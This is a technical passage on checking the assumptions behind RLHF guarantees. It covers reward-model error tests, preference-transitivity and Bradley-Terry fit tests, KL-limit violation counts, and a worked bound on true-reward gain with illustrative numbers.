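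To test the errors themselves, rather than the rewards, a developer needs human ratings or, as a stand-in, ratings from a stronger reward model. The developer can also use these ratings to test whether the errors are independent of quality, by grouping responses by rating and comparing the errors in each group. If the errors are independent of quality, their average and spread should be the same in every group.

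### Comparing the proxy with fresh human labels

A developer can also test the reward model against new human labels. The developer takes new prompts, samples two responses to each from the reference policy and two from the trained policy, and has annotators pick the better response in each pair. The reward model should agree with the annotators about as often on the trained policy's pairs as on the reference policy's. With 500 pairs from each policy and agreement near 70%, a drop of less than about 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

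If annotators give numerical ratings, the developer can compare correlations instead, but the correlation can fall after training even if the errors don't grow. Suppose that under the reference policy the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If training makes responses more uniform, so that the true reward's standard deviation falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.51 even though the errors have not changed in size. It is therefore better to compare the average error under each policy.

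These labels cost money and share the annotators' biases. If annotators overrate long, confident answers, the reward model has probably learned to do the same, and checking it against new labels from similar people won't reveal this bias.

### Testing for cycles

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, write that researchers rarely verify whether differences between scores can explain all comparisons. Their tests find the best-fitting scores and add up the squared differences between the observed and fitted results. The total is always zero if the compared pairs form no closed loop. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the tests cannot detect a lack of fit in them.

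To test for cycles, a developer therefore has to sample at least three responses to a prompt and have annotators compare every pair many times. For each group of three responses, Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test measures how much better unrestricted preferences fit the data than the best-fitting intransitive ones, as twice the difference in log-likelihood. The test accepts transitivity if the smallest of these values is above 4.23, which allows an error rate of about 5%.

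The test needs more labels when preferences are closer to an even split. If annotators prefer one response 60% of the time in each of three pairs, it needs about 105 comparisons per pair, or 315 for the prompt. At 55%, it needs about 1,300 for the prompt. AI annotators make this many labels affordable, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used them to test a stricter form of transitivity.

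Preferences can pass Toyoda's test without fitting the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 51% of the time, their preferences are transitive, but under the model they would prefer A to C 84% of the time. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of the complete model.

With enough data, almost any test will find some violation of an assumption, so the size of the violation is more useful than its statistical significance. For example, the Chatbot Arena analysis measured how far the votes departed from the model, so a developer can judge whether a departure of that size matters.

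### Counting violations of a divergence limit

Trust region masking, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, already counts the responses that break its KL limit. The count needs no extra model runs, because the sampling and training programs calculate the next-token probabilities anyway. But storing those probabilities takes about 1.2 gigabytes for one 4,096-token response, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number.

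The paper also gives formulas that take less computation and use only the sampled token's ratio $\rho$. It recommends $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ for flagging individual tokens and $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$ for averages. Both are zero if the sampled token kept its probability, even if the probabilities of all the other tokens changed.

The surrogate can be far from correct even when the rejection rate is low. Rejected responses tend to have very large ratios, so leaving out even a few can change the surrogate's value greatly.

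### A complete check with illustrative numbers

Suppose a developer rates responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to know whether training improved the true reward. Let $g$ be the gain in learned reward, $G$ the gain in true reward and $s$ the standard deviation of the reward model's error under the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits the change in the mean error to $s\sqrt{C^{\pi}-1}$, so

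$$G \ \ge\ g - s\sqrt{C^{\pi}-1}.$$

First, the developer collects several ratings for each of 400 reference responses and compares each response's average rating with its learned reward. After subtracting the variance from annotator disagreement, the developer gets $s = 0.10$. The developer then samples 2,000 responses from each of two checkpoints and computes their learned rewards and density ratios.

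| Quantity | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.2 nats | 3 nats |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.5 | 400 |
| Gain in learned reward | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Largest possible change in mean error | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| Guaranteed gain in true reward | 0.02 | None |

The bound is vacuous for the late checkpoint. The KL divergence alone would have been enough to show this, because 3 nats implies a coverage coefficient of at least 20, which already allows the mean error to change by 0.44.

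The 400 responses are too few to confirm the early checkpoint's small apparent guaranteed gain. Even with no huge errors in that sample, up to about 0.75% of all responses could have them. If each of those errors could be as large as 1, $s$ could be 0.13 and the change in the mean error could be 0.094, more than the entire gain in learned reward. With 2,000 rated responses and no huge errors, the guaranteed gain would be about 0.014, before allowing for sampling error in the other measurements.

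The developer could instead have annotators rate 400 responses from the early checkpoint. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing these ratings with the reference policy's would measure the true gain to within about 0.03, without relying on a theorem. For a single checkpoint, this is usually the better use of labels. The bound is more useful when there are many checkpoints, because the same estimate of $s$ applies to all of them and each new checkpoint requires only computation.

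### Why samples can refute a premise but not confirm it

Many assumptions must hold for every response or context that a model could reach. As with the divergence limit, one violation disproves such an assumption, but samples without a violation show only that violations are rare. This is not enough for a theorem that depends on the maximum.

Even that conclusion applies only to the policy that produced the samples, and further training can make the violations common. Adversarial search can find violations that random sampling would miss, but a search that finds none may just have been too weak.

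Other assumptions concern models that nobody has trained. The guarantee for χPO assumes a bound on the implicit rewards of every policy in the class, so samples from one policy can't confirm that the bound holds. Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the optimal policy, is even harder to check because no one can compute that policy's probabilities.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making a premise true by design. If a program clips every reward to between 0 and 1, the rewards are bounded on all responses, including unseen ones. Theorems about averages of bounded quantities are also easier to use, because developers can estimate such an average from samples to within a known margin, as in the worked check.

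Tran and colleagues recommend measuring the quantities that appear in a proof, as they did with $K$, instead of trying to verify global assumptions. But such a measurement describes a finished run, and the next run may be different.

### Theory as a guide to design

A common defense of these theorems is that they help researchers find good methods even where the guarantees do not apply. The history of optimization supports this. AdaGrad came from choosing, among algorithms with different learning rates, the one that minimized an upper bound for convex problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but AdaGrad inspired Adam, whose variants now train most language models.

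Theory gives better guidance when its assumptions are more realistic. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that earlier theory prescribes tiny, constant learning rates that are very different from those that work best. It replaces the usual smoothness assumption with one that allows each layer to behave differently, and finds that this matches measurements from training NanoGPT, a small language model. It then uses the new assumption to derive separate learning rates for different groups of parameters.

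A theorem used in this way is a hypothesis about what matters, so it should predict the effects of changes. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested whether the effective horizon could predict how much adding intermediate rewards would speed up learning. For PPO, its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.48, compared with 0.20 for an older bound based on how far ahead rewards matter. For DQN, another standard algorithm, the older bound did better, at 0.70 compared with 0.35.

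Alignment researchers can run similar tests by changing only the feature that should matter according to a theorem. Mao and colleagues did this by shuffling their position-dependent limits, and the result supported trust-region theory. Another test, in which masking by the average divergence worked better than masking by the maximum, supported the theory less.
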